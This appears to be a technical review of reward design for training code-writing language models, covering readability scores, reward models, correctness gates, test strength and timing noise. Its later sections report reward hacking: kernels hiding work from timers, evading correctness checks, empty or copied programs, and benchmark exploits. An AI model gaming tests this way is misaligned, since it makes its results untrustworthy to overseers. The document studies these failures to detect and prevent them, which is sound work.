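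Kadam's review collects evidence on the usual substitutes for readability, including cognitive complexity. A meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code found that cognitive complexity is related to how long people take to understand code and how hard they say it is, but results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. Complexity measures may mostly reflect length. In 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, they carried little information once the comparison accounted for size.

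The measures can also contradict each other. In tests of MaintainCoder, a system meant to write maintainable code, the maintainability index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions. The index gives an effectively empty program, like D, a perfect 100%.

Model judges don't necessarily match people's opinions more closely. On the CoReEval benchmark, the correlation between judges' readability scores and human ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement. An older statistical model reached 0.31 for Java. Every judge that Moon and colleagues tested also changed its scores after edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. Those edits can make code more readable, but a policy could also learn to add uninformative comments.

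More recent judges may be better. Kadam compared the grades of Claude Opus 5.5 with ratings by two people, himself and an engineer at his company. The judge agreed with their average rating about as well as they agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.66). The number of maintainability problems found by an analyser, a program that checks code without running it, also tracked Kadam's own ratings closely (correlation of −0.81). But a score that tracks readability across a varied sample can stop doing so once a model learns to raise it.

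### How accurate are learned reward models?

Most reward models for code have learned mainly to recognise working programs. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested how well such models judge other qualities. Its benchmark contains about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. One program in each pair is better on a particular criterion, and the reward model has to score it higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

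About 1,500 of the pairs concern readability and maintainability. Most come from GitHub, where a developer changed a file to improve its style and the project accepted the change, so the later version counts as better. Several language models helped discard changes that had more than one purpose.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Readability and maintainability | Correctness |
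|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32B | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 86.1 | 91.8 |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 75.5 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 65.8 | 88.8 |
| AceCodeRM, 32B | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| R3-Qwen3, 14B | 25.0 | 56.8 |

The Nemotron model was slightly more accurate than Athene-RM on correctness but almost ten points worse on readability, so a model that judges correctness well may still judge style poorly. AceCodeRM, which specialises in code, scored slightly below chance. R3-Qwen3 writes out its grade as text. Paul and colleagues note that such grades are often too coarse to separate two programs, and ties probably explain why R3-Qwen3 scored so far below 50%.

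Paul and colleagues trained the Themis models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many of these pairs also came from GitHub changes, although from different projects and an earlier period. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from having been trained on similar pairs. The labels don't reflect readability alone, because changes that improve a program's style often also alter what it does.

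A designer has to convert such a score to a fixed range before using it in a weighted sum or a gate. The model is trained only to make the difference between two scores predict which program people prefer, so the score has no natural minimum or maximum. Even the best model is wrong on about one pair in eight. A policy trained to raise the score may expose more errors than the benchmark did, because it can write programs unlike any in the test pairs.

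### A reward with half its weight on quality

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* reports the most direct test of adding a quality score. Its analyser combines Pylint and other existing tools with newly written checks. The score covers much more than readability, because the analyser looks for security risks, inefficient patterns and poor error handling as well as complicated functions, unused code, poor names and missing documentation.

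Each problem that the analyser finds adds to a total, W, according to its severity. The lowest of the five levels adds 0.5, low severity adds 1, medium 2.5, high 5 and critical 10. The quality score is

quality = 1/(1 + W)

A program with no problems scores 1, and one low-severity problem halves that to 0.5. Going from ten low-severity problems to eleven lowers the score by less than 0.01. A model therefore gains a lot by making nearly clean code perfect but little by making small improvements to very untidy code. The problem total isn't divided by the program's length, so longer programs tend to score worse. The quality-trained models did write shorter code on average.

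The full reward is

R = 0.2·format + 0.3·(pass rate) + 0.5·quality

These weights fail the inversion condition by a wide margin because quality counts for more than the entire test score. An empty function with no reported problems earns 0.7, which is more than the 0.67 earned by a program that passes every test but has two low-severity problems.

If we use the readability scores of the five example programs as the measure of quality, and all five have the right format, the rewards are as follows.

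| Program | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (nested loops) | Yes | 0.95 |
| C (fails one test) | No | 0.92 |
| E (sorts first) | Yes | 0.75 |
| D (empty function) | No | 0.70 |
| B (dense lookup table) | Yes | 0.65 |

B, the fastest correct program, now ranks below the empty function. C earns more than two of the three correct programs.

The researchers trained three small models on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they found the standard problem sets too simple to show many differences in quality. In the new problems, the model had to improve existing code, some of which had needless steps such as converting category names into hashes. They trained each model twice, once with the quality score in the reward and once without it. The table gives the results on problems held back from training. The last column shows the pass rate above which an honest attempt earns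 more than a clean empty function, calculated from the average quality in the runs without the quality score.

| Model | Quality, without → with | Pass rate, without → with | Pass rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 56.7% → 69.0% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 60.1% → 60.9% | 24% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 30.5% → 21.7% | 35% |

Quality rose for all three models. Correctness rose for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and fell for OLMo, whose pass rate dropped by more than a quarter. The paper nevertheless concludes that there was no loss of correctness. Under the reward's weights, OLMo's drop in correctness lowered its reward by 0.026 and its gain in quality raised it by 0.037, so the two changes together increased the reward.

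OLMo was also the only model whose pass rate without the quality reward was too low to earn more reward than an empty function would. This fits the earlier argument that, under a weighted sum, weak models earn more by submitting empty functions than by trying to solve the problem. But three models are too few to test that argument, and the paper doesn't report how many programs were empty.

A correctness gate would stop wrong programs from earning the quality score, but these weights could still reward a less accurate model. A correct program would earn 0.3 for passing the tests and up to 0.5 more for quality. By the earlier bound for a hard gate, the model could lose up to 62.5% of its correct answers and still earn a higher average reward.

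The experiment also included a human check, which few studies of this kind have. People compared programs written by the two versions of Qwen, without knowing which version wrote which, and chose the one of higher quality. They preferred the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%), so the higher scores reflected a difference that people could see.

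It is less clear that readability explains this preference. The quality-trained version of Qwen also passed more tests, and the question was about quality in general, so some of the preference may have been for code that worked better. The researchers didn't repeat the check for OLMo, where correctness and quality diverged.

The published examples are mixed. In one, the quality-trained model removed an unused import, annotated the type of data the function expects and replaced a clumsy loop. In another, it computed a hash of the input and never used it.

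### Type checks as a quality score

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, reduced quality to a yes-or-no score. Their method, REAL, uses the reward

R = α·m + (1 − α)·q

Here m is 1 if an analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise, q is the pass rate, and α is the weight on quality. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. The paper's overview describes averaging the two scores, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

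The maintainability analyser is MyPy, which checks types in Python code. It reports missing annotations, which are labels for the kinds of values a function takes and returns. It also reports operations on incompatible values, such as dividing text by a number.

These checks are useful but cover little of what makes code readable. Program B would get the maximum quality score if it had full annotations, despite its one-letter names, while program A would get 0 if it lacked an annotation, however clear the rest of its code was. Some of the other faults that MyPy finds would crash the program, so the quality score partly measures correctness again.

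Suppose A, C and D have full annotations and B and E don't. With equal weights, A earns 1, C earns 0.95, and B, D and E all earn 0.5. D, the empty function, thus ties with B and E, which are correct, and C scores well above them despite failing one test in ten. On a problem with ten tests, the readability weight α would have to be below 1/11, or about 9%, to rule out inversions.

The penalty for crashing is another incentive to give up. A fully annotated attempt that either passes every test or crashes must pass more than 75% of the time to earn more on average than an annotated empty function. Attempts that run but give wrong answers don't have this problem, because they still earn the 0.5 for quality.

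Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their maintainability experiment used 2,038 programming problems for training and 519 for testing. They report that REAL generally produced a higher share of programs that passed both the tests and the analyser than other methods did. But the same analysers supplied the reward and measured the result, as Kadam points out, so this doesn't show that a developer would find the code easier to maintain.

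### Training on quality alone

Yao and colleagues included the tests because training on quality alone had failed. In early experiments on security problems, the model learned to write empty code or comments, which contained nothing for the analyser to flag. Kadam cites a second study in which rewarding a model only on an analyser's output led it to write short or empty code.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards and found that one based only on a linter could do better than one based on tests. They trained two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

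The simplest reward checked only that the answer contained code, and the second checked that the code had valid syntax. The third was the code's score out of ten from Pylint, a Python linter, divided by ten. The fourth measured similarity to a reference solution, and the last was based on tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on the hardest third of the difficulty groups. A problem counted as solved only if all three of the model's attempts passed.

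| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |

DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher on HumanEval when trained with the Pylint reward than with the test reward. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model rarely passed any tests on hard problems, so the test reward gave it little to learn from. Pylint gives a graded score to every program with valid syntax, and it catches some faults that break programs, such as undefined names.

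The result is weaker evidence about code quality than it seems. A reward that only checked whether an answer contained code led to almost the same HumanEval score as the Pylint reward, a difference of about three problems out of 164. The unusual result is the low score with the test reward. For Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward was best on HumanEval but almost worst on LiveCodeBench. The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much any reward improved them.

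It is unclear why the Pylint reward didn't lead to empty functions. The model got no Pylint score if its answer contained no code, which rules out a blank answer but not a function that does nothing. GRPO can reinforce only programs the model writes, so empty functions may have been too rare at the start to be reinforced.

Combining the rewards didn't reliably help. With hard training problems, some combinations made answers much longer without increasing the number of problems solved. With medium-difficulty training problems, combinations gave the best results on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness and length, so their results don't show whether a Pylint reward made the code easier to read.

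### Fewer warnings without better code

Kadam tested whether code with fewer warnings also scores better on other measures of quality. One technique was an analyser loop, in which the model writes a program, receives up to three of the analysers' warnings and revises the code. The system keeps the revision if it still passes the example tests and has fewer warnings.

He compared the loop with best-of-four sampling, in which the model writes four separate programs. The system discards those that fail the example tests and keeps the one with the fewest weighted warnings. Both methods allow a similar number of model calls and use the same analysers, but only the loop shows the analysers' warnings to the model.

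| Model | Problems per 1,000 lines, best of four | Problems per 1,000 lines, loop | Judge's score, one attempt | Judge's score, best of four | Judge's score, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

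The loop roughly halved the number of maintainability problems. The judge, which scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, rated the loop's code higher than code from a single attempt on three of the four models, but lower than the best-of-four code on all four. Removing warnings therefore doesn't necessarily make code worse, but the warning count can improve much more than the code does.

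A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop's code clearly lower on three models. Human raters scored it 0.14 points below best-of-four code, which is within the margin of error of about 0.26. All the quality scores include programs that fail their tests, so a short, useless program could have raised a technique's score.

People also reject code that passes an analyser's checks. Kadam cites a user study of a system called CORE in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed.

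The same pattern appeared when he compared 66 published techniques for improving readability, speed or security on Gemma 4 31B. By point estimates, 51 of them beat a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted. But only one beat best-of-n sampling on its main measure by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 were clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins. The comparison is less fair to training because the sampling baseline used about four calls per problem, while most of the trained models used one. Even so, anyone considering a readability reward should first check whether sampling several programs and picking the cleanest works as well.

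The wider literature is of little help because only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review examined any quality besides correctness and the one they targeted. Among the 124 studies of training methods, 15 did. Kadam is the review's only author, and Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the code, also screened the studies and extracted their data. A second person checked samples of the screening and extraction and agreed with the model on 91% of titles and abstracts, but on only 79% of the judgments about whether a technique had helped or harmed a quality.

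### When speed and readability conflict

Some apparent conflicts between speed and readability come from carelessly written code. Program B is hard to read because of its dense layout and one-letter names, neither of which makes it faster. A correct lookup table in clear code would be about as fast as B and as readable as A.

In other cases, the faster method is harder to follow. The two functions below find the largest sum of any k neighbouring numbers in a list, assuming k is at least 1 and at most the list's length.

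```python
def largest_sum_clear(values, k):
    return max(sum(values[i:i + k])
               for i in range(len(values) - k + 1))

def largest_sum_fast(values, k):
    total = best = sum(values[:k])
    for i in range(k, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - k]
        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The first function closely follows the task description, but it adds up every group from scratch. The second moves along the list, adding the number that enters the group and subtracting the one that leaves it. For 100,000 numbers in groups of 1,000, the first does about 99 million additions and the second about 200,000 additions and subtractions. A reader has to work out why the subtraction is correct, though a short comment would help.

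Most automatic readability scores would miss this trade-off. Each function has one loop and no "if", so their cyclomatic complexity is the same, and a linter would rate their names and layout about the same. If their readability scores tie, even a small weight on efficiency gives the second function the higher reward. In a lexicographic ordering, readability could decide between them only if they fell into the same speed bucket, which is unlikely with such a large difference in speed.

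None of the experiments in this section rewards correctness, speed and readability together and then measures each with an independent tool. Kadam's training run comes closest. He used GRPO to train two Gemma 4 models, rewarding code for passing tests and having no analyser warnings, and measured speed without rewarding it. He says there is almost no evidence on trade-offs between qualities such as speed and readability.

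Taking the best of four sampled programs in both cases, the trained models had about a third fewer maintainability problems than the untrained ones. The judge's score rose by 0.17 points for the 26B model and hardly changed for the 31B model. Speed didn't clearly fall on any of three benchmarks. Correctness on HumanEval+ rose by 6.5 points for the 26B model and fell by 5.7 for the 31B model, but didn't clearly change for either model on newer contest problems. In this experiment, removing warnings didn't noticeably slow the code, but the reward gave the models no reason to choose a faster, less readable method.

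## How do weak tests and noisy timing defeat a well-designed reward?

A correctness gate blocks a wrong program only if it fails a test. If the tests miss a bug, the program counts as correct and gets a speed bonus. That bonus may be larger than a working program's, because skipping a necessary step usually saves time.

Program C fails only one of the ten tests. Without that test, it would count as correct, with an efficiency of 0.95 and a readability of 0.9. Under the hard gate with λ = 1, its reward would be 1.93, compared with 1.66 for B, the best correct program. A lexicographic ordering would also put C first, because C is slightly faster than B. In Pareto-based selection, C would dominate all three correct programs and be the only program on the front.

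The missing test does less harm when correctness is the whole reward. A, B, C and E would then all have an advantage of +0.2, so the update would make C more likely but wouldn't reinforce it more than the correct programs. Under the hard gate, C's advantage is +0.62, compared with +0.35 for B, +0.19 for E and +0.17 for A.

Random tests can easily miss a rare case. If 2% of random inputs trigger a bug, 10 tests miss it 82% of the time, and 100 tests still miss it 13% of the time.

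### Building stronger tests

Chambon and colleagues took their problems from DeepMind Code Contests, a public dataset that includes people's correct and incorrect submissions. They wrote new tests for 257 problems to find out how many incorrect submissions the original tests accepted. On average, 8.27% of the incorrect submissions passed the original tests, but only 2.11% also passed the new ones. The number of problems on which more than 5% of incorrect submissions passed fell from 81 to 27.

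Even a small rate of missed bugs matters when most programs are wrong. Suppose a model writes correct code 20% of the time, and its wrong programs pass the tests as often as wrong programs written by people do. About a quarter of the programs that pass the original tests would be wrong, compared with about 8% of those that pass the new tests.

To make the new tests, a language model read each problem and one correct human solution, then wrote code that generates inputs. It did this ten times per problem, producing 15 inputs each time. The expected outputs came from human solutions, because the model's mistakes would have become part of the tests if it had written them. The researchers ran up to ten correct human solutions on each set of inputs and kept the set only if at least two solutions agreed on all 15 outputs. They made one collection of small and unusual inputs to check correctness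 and another of large inputs to measure speed.

New tests can also reject correct programs. Before any filtering, the average share of supposedly correct submissions that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. Some of the rejected submissions had bugs that the original tests had missed. On one problem, the new tests caught 26 wrong submissions and rejected only three supposedly correct ones, all of which had bugs. On another, the inputs were so large that 88% of the correct submissions failed, mostly by running out of time.

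The researchers therefore filtered out correctness tests on which too many correct submissions crashed, gave wrong answers or ran out of time. They dropped a problem if more than a quarter of its correct submissions still failed, or if more than 5% of its incorrect ones still passed. These filters may remove some of the hardest problems along with the faulty tests.

### How noisy are running times?

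Short programs are hard to time accurately. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), an early project on training models to speed up programs, reports timings for 500 pairs of identical programs. The second program appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the first on average, and 1.91 times as fast in the top 5% of pairs.

Averaging speedup ratios can produce such a gain even when neither program is faster. If each program takes one or two seconds with equal probability, the four possible pairs of timings give speedups of 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, which average 1.125. The project switched to gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same program the same time on every run.

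Chambon and colleagues found larger errors when they timed programs on the machines used for training. They reran unchanged programs 425 times across 23 problems, outside any training run, and ranked each program against the same human solutions. On a typical problem, a program's best and worst average positions differed by 41.2 percentage points. The standard deviation was 11 points.

Errors of this size can decide whether a program earns a speed bonus. Suppose the reward gives the bonus to the fastest 30%, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11 points. A program whose true position is 40% would get the bonus about 18% of the time, while one at 25% would miss it about a third of the time.

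Noise can also make a problem look more useful for training than it is. Running times appeared to vary enough for a speed reward on 81.1% of problems when measured on the training machines, but on only 48.2% when measured on isolated machines. No formula the researchers tried could convert the training-machine timings into the isolated-machine timings.

Timing jobs failed more often when the training machines were also running other work. Even with no added load, 294 of 724 jobs failed to finish, and 613 failed when background work demanded twice the machine's processor capacity. Seven attempts to train with speed tests on these machines all crashed before completing a third of the planned 5,000 updates.

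### What isolated machines and larger tests repaired

The researchers solved this by running the programs on a separate service that reserves processor cores for each job. The standard deviation of a program's position then fell to about 2 points, although they measured this on a different set of problems. With an error this small, the program at 40% would almost never get the bonus by chance, and the one at 25% would miss it less than 1% of the time.

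Larger tests help because a fixed delay matters less when a program runs for longer. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and the larger speed tests took 0.334 seconds. But many of the larger tests are still short, so a delay of 53 milliseconds would make up at least half the measured time in 52.4% of their runs, compared with 75.9% on LiveCodeBench, whose tests are short like the original ones.

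The problems also need tests that take different amounts of time. Chambon and colleagues kept a problem if the spread of the middle half of its test times was at least 30% of the median. After 5,000 updates with a reward for ranking in the fastest 30%, a model trained on the selected problems wrote correct programs in that group 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a model trained on the rejected problems. With a correctness-only reward, the choice of problems made little difference (9.3% and 8.3%).

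The isolated service had its own problems. Its speed changed over time, so new timings no longer matched the stored times of the human solutions. Rankings based on the old and new times had a correlation of only 0.54. The researchers reran human solutions on 33 problems and fitted a correction:

new time = 0.63 × stored time + 0.053 seconds

The correction raised the correlation to 0.96 but didn't remove all the bias. When the researchers ranked one model-written program per problem against freshly timed human solutions, the average position was 48.3%. It was 67.9% with the uncorrected times and 39.4% with the corrected ones, so the correction made the programs look somewhat too fast.

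Small errors in this correction can greatly change published scores. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness, lowering the constant by 15 milliseconds cut the share of programs that were correct and in the fastest tenth from 38.8% to 1.2%. The ranking of the trained models mostly stayed the same, so these scores are better for comparing models under identical conditions than as absolute measures. Training was much less sensitive to the correction, as eight 7-billion-parameter models trained with different corrections scored between 39.3% and 41.9% under the same evaluation.

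The service also sometimes failed to return a usable result. In the worst few minutes of one run, 41.6% of executions fell back on the training machines. The researchers accepted the results from those machines for correctness tests. For speed tests, they counted a successful fallback as taking the full ten seconds, because a time measured on the training machines could have made a slow program look fast. Skipping the affected tests would have been riskier, since a skipped test might have been the only one to catch a bug.

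### When a program can fool the timer

Random timing errors mostly slow learning down, because they don't consistently favor any one way of writing a program. A flaw in the testing or timing code does more damage, because training reinforces any trick that reliably exploits it.

Several developers have reported such flaws in systems that write GPU kernels. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained to speed up kernels on KernelBench, a benchmark that timed only the GPU's main work queue. In the first version, 82 of 250 programs moved work to other queues, where the timer didn't count it. The apparent 18-fold overall speedup therefore doesn't show how much faster the programs really were. Waiting for every queue to finish before stopping the timer would remove this advantage.

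Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside researchers couldn't reproduce the speedups. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let programs avoid the correctness check. The system used evolutionary search, so the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

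Even an empty program can pass a faulty check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing as a common trick. These kernels can pass when the checker reads memory that still holds an earlier correct answer. Program D, the empty function, would then get perfect scores for correctness, efficiency and readability, and no scheme could rank another program above it.

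Weak models may be especially likely to learn such tricks. *Kevin* (2025) describes early experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel. The kernels it did write usually failed, so the copies were probably the only programs that received a positive reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then magnified their advantage.

Switching to a stronger model reduced copying but didn't end the problem. On tasks that required combining several operations, the new model rewrote the easy ones and left the slow, important ones to the existing library. The researchers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that called the library's operations. This rule works for a narrow task, but in ordinary software, calling a fast library is often the right solution.

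A real speedup can also be a poor reward. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaced raw speedup as its reward because some operations are much easier to speed up than others, and reports that the change clearly improved the results.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can find many of these problems without training a model. Chambon and colleagues built a simulator that replays human solutions through the reward, using previously measured running times. It starts with weak solutions, moves gradually to better ones, and records how often they earn the reward. The model will get little signal if almost no solutions earn the reward, and the reward can't distinguish good programs from mediocre ones if almost all of them do.

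The researchers used the simulator to discard unpromising designs, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the rest. They compared several measures from the simulator with the share of the trained model's programs that were both correct and in the fastest 30%.

| Measure from the simulator | Correlation with the trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Distance from a straight line on which reward rises in step with solution quality | −0.83 |
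| How consistently the reward rises with quality | 0.79 |
| How steeply the reward rises with quality | 0.72 |
| How noisy the curve is | 0.00 |

These correlations are strong, but the reported significance levels imply that they rest on only about 18 training runs. The runs also exclude the designs that the simulator had rejected, so they can't show whether any of those would have worked. Even so, replaying stored solutions takes far less compute than a full training run.

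Human solutions are a limited test because their authors weren't trying to exploit the reward. The designer should also score deliberately wrong programs, including empty functions, programs that return their input unchanged, and fast programs that omit one rare case. Comparing the scores of each correct program with each wrong one shows whether the reward causes an inversion. The five example programs form six such pairs.

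| Reward | Inversions, all ten tests | Ties, all ten tests | Inversions without the test C fails | Ties without the test C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), pass rate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted sum (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), strict correctness | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Smooth gate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two-gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

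The count is useful only if the designer knows from another source which programs are wrong. If the same nine tests determined both the reward and the labels, C would count as correct and the hard gate would appear to have no inversions. The collapsed and two-gate rewards limit the damage from the missing test because they don't reward C for being faster than B. But C still ties with B and E and ranks above A, which is slow but correct.

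To test the readability score, the designer can add empty comments, unused variables or needless functions to a correct program and see whether its reward rises. If it does, the model may learn to pad its code, just as it may learn to satisfy an analyser without writing clearer programs. The designer can also score the same program many times. The spread of its rewards shows how much two programs' rewards must differ before the difference can be distinguished from noise.

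The designer can find problems where giving up earns more reward than trying by sampling programs from the untrained model and comparing their average reward on each problem with that of an empty function. Counting inversions won't reveal these problems, and training on them is likely to teach the model to give up.

### Watching training and testing the result

During training, the combined reward can rise while correctness falls, even under a hard gate, so the designer should log each score separately. Recording efficiency and readability only for correct programs also helps keep a change in the number of failures from looking like a change in quality.

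The log should also include raw running times and execution failures. Chambon and colleagues compared two runs with the same settings. One had almost no visible execution failures, but its reward averaged −0.14 between updates 1,000 and 9,000 and fluctuated widely. The other's reward averaged +0.34 over the same period and was much steadier, despite visible failures near the end of the run. A slower timing service may have caused the difference, though random variation in training could also explain it. Timing a few fixed programs regularly would help detect such a slowdown, but too many checks would slow the service further.

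Hidden tests show whether the model is exploiting gaps in the tests used for its reward. If 80% of its programs pass the reward's tests and 72% also pass a more thorough hidden set, at least one in ten of the programs rewarded as correct is wrong. If the designer adds the hidden tests to the reward, the next evaluation needs new hidden tests.

A second benchmark can expose problems that more tests of the same kind would miss. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. The researchers became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks didn't show the same jump, and they found and fixed a flaw that the model had been exploiting.

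Some tricks pass every automatic check, so someone needs to read a sample of the programs with the highest rewards. For example, a benchmark described in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* counts a change as successful only if the code still works and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Its developers warn that a change can meet both conditions and still game the tests.

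Reading the programs also shows how the model has learned to make them faster. Chambon and colleagues compared the fastest correct programs from two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained for speed and one only for correctness. The speed-trained model was faster on 200 of the 224 problems with a clear winner. A language model then sorted 174 of the differences by cause. The speed-trained model won by reading input or writing output more efficiently in 47% of these cases, by small savings such as tighter loops in 34%, and by using a method whose running time grows more slowly with input size in only 13%.

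The speed-trained models also tended to remove class wrappers and other structure that the contest tests didn't need. LiveCodeBench's test system uses some of that structure to call the program, so the researchers had to test the models through plain input and output instead. In ordinary software, removing it could break other code that depends on it.
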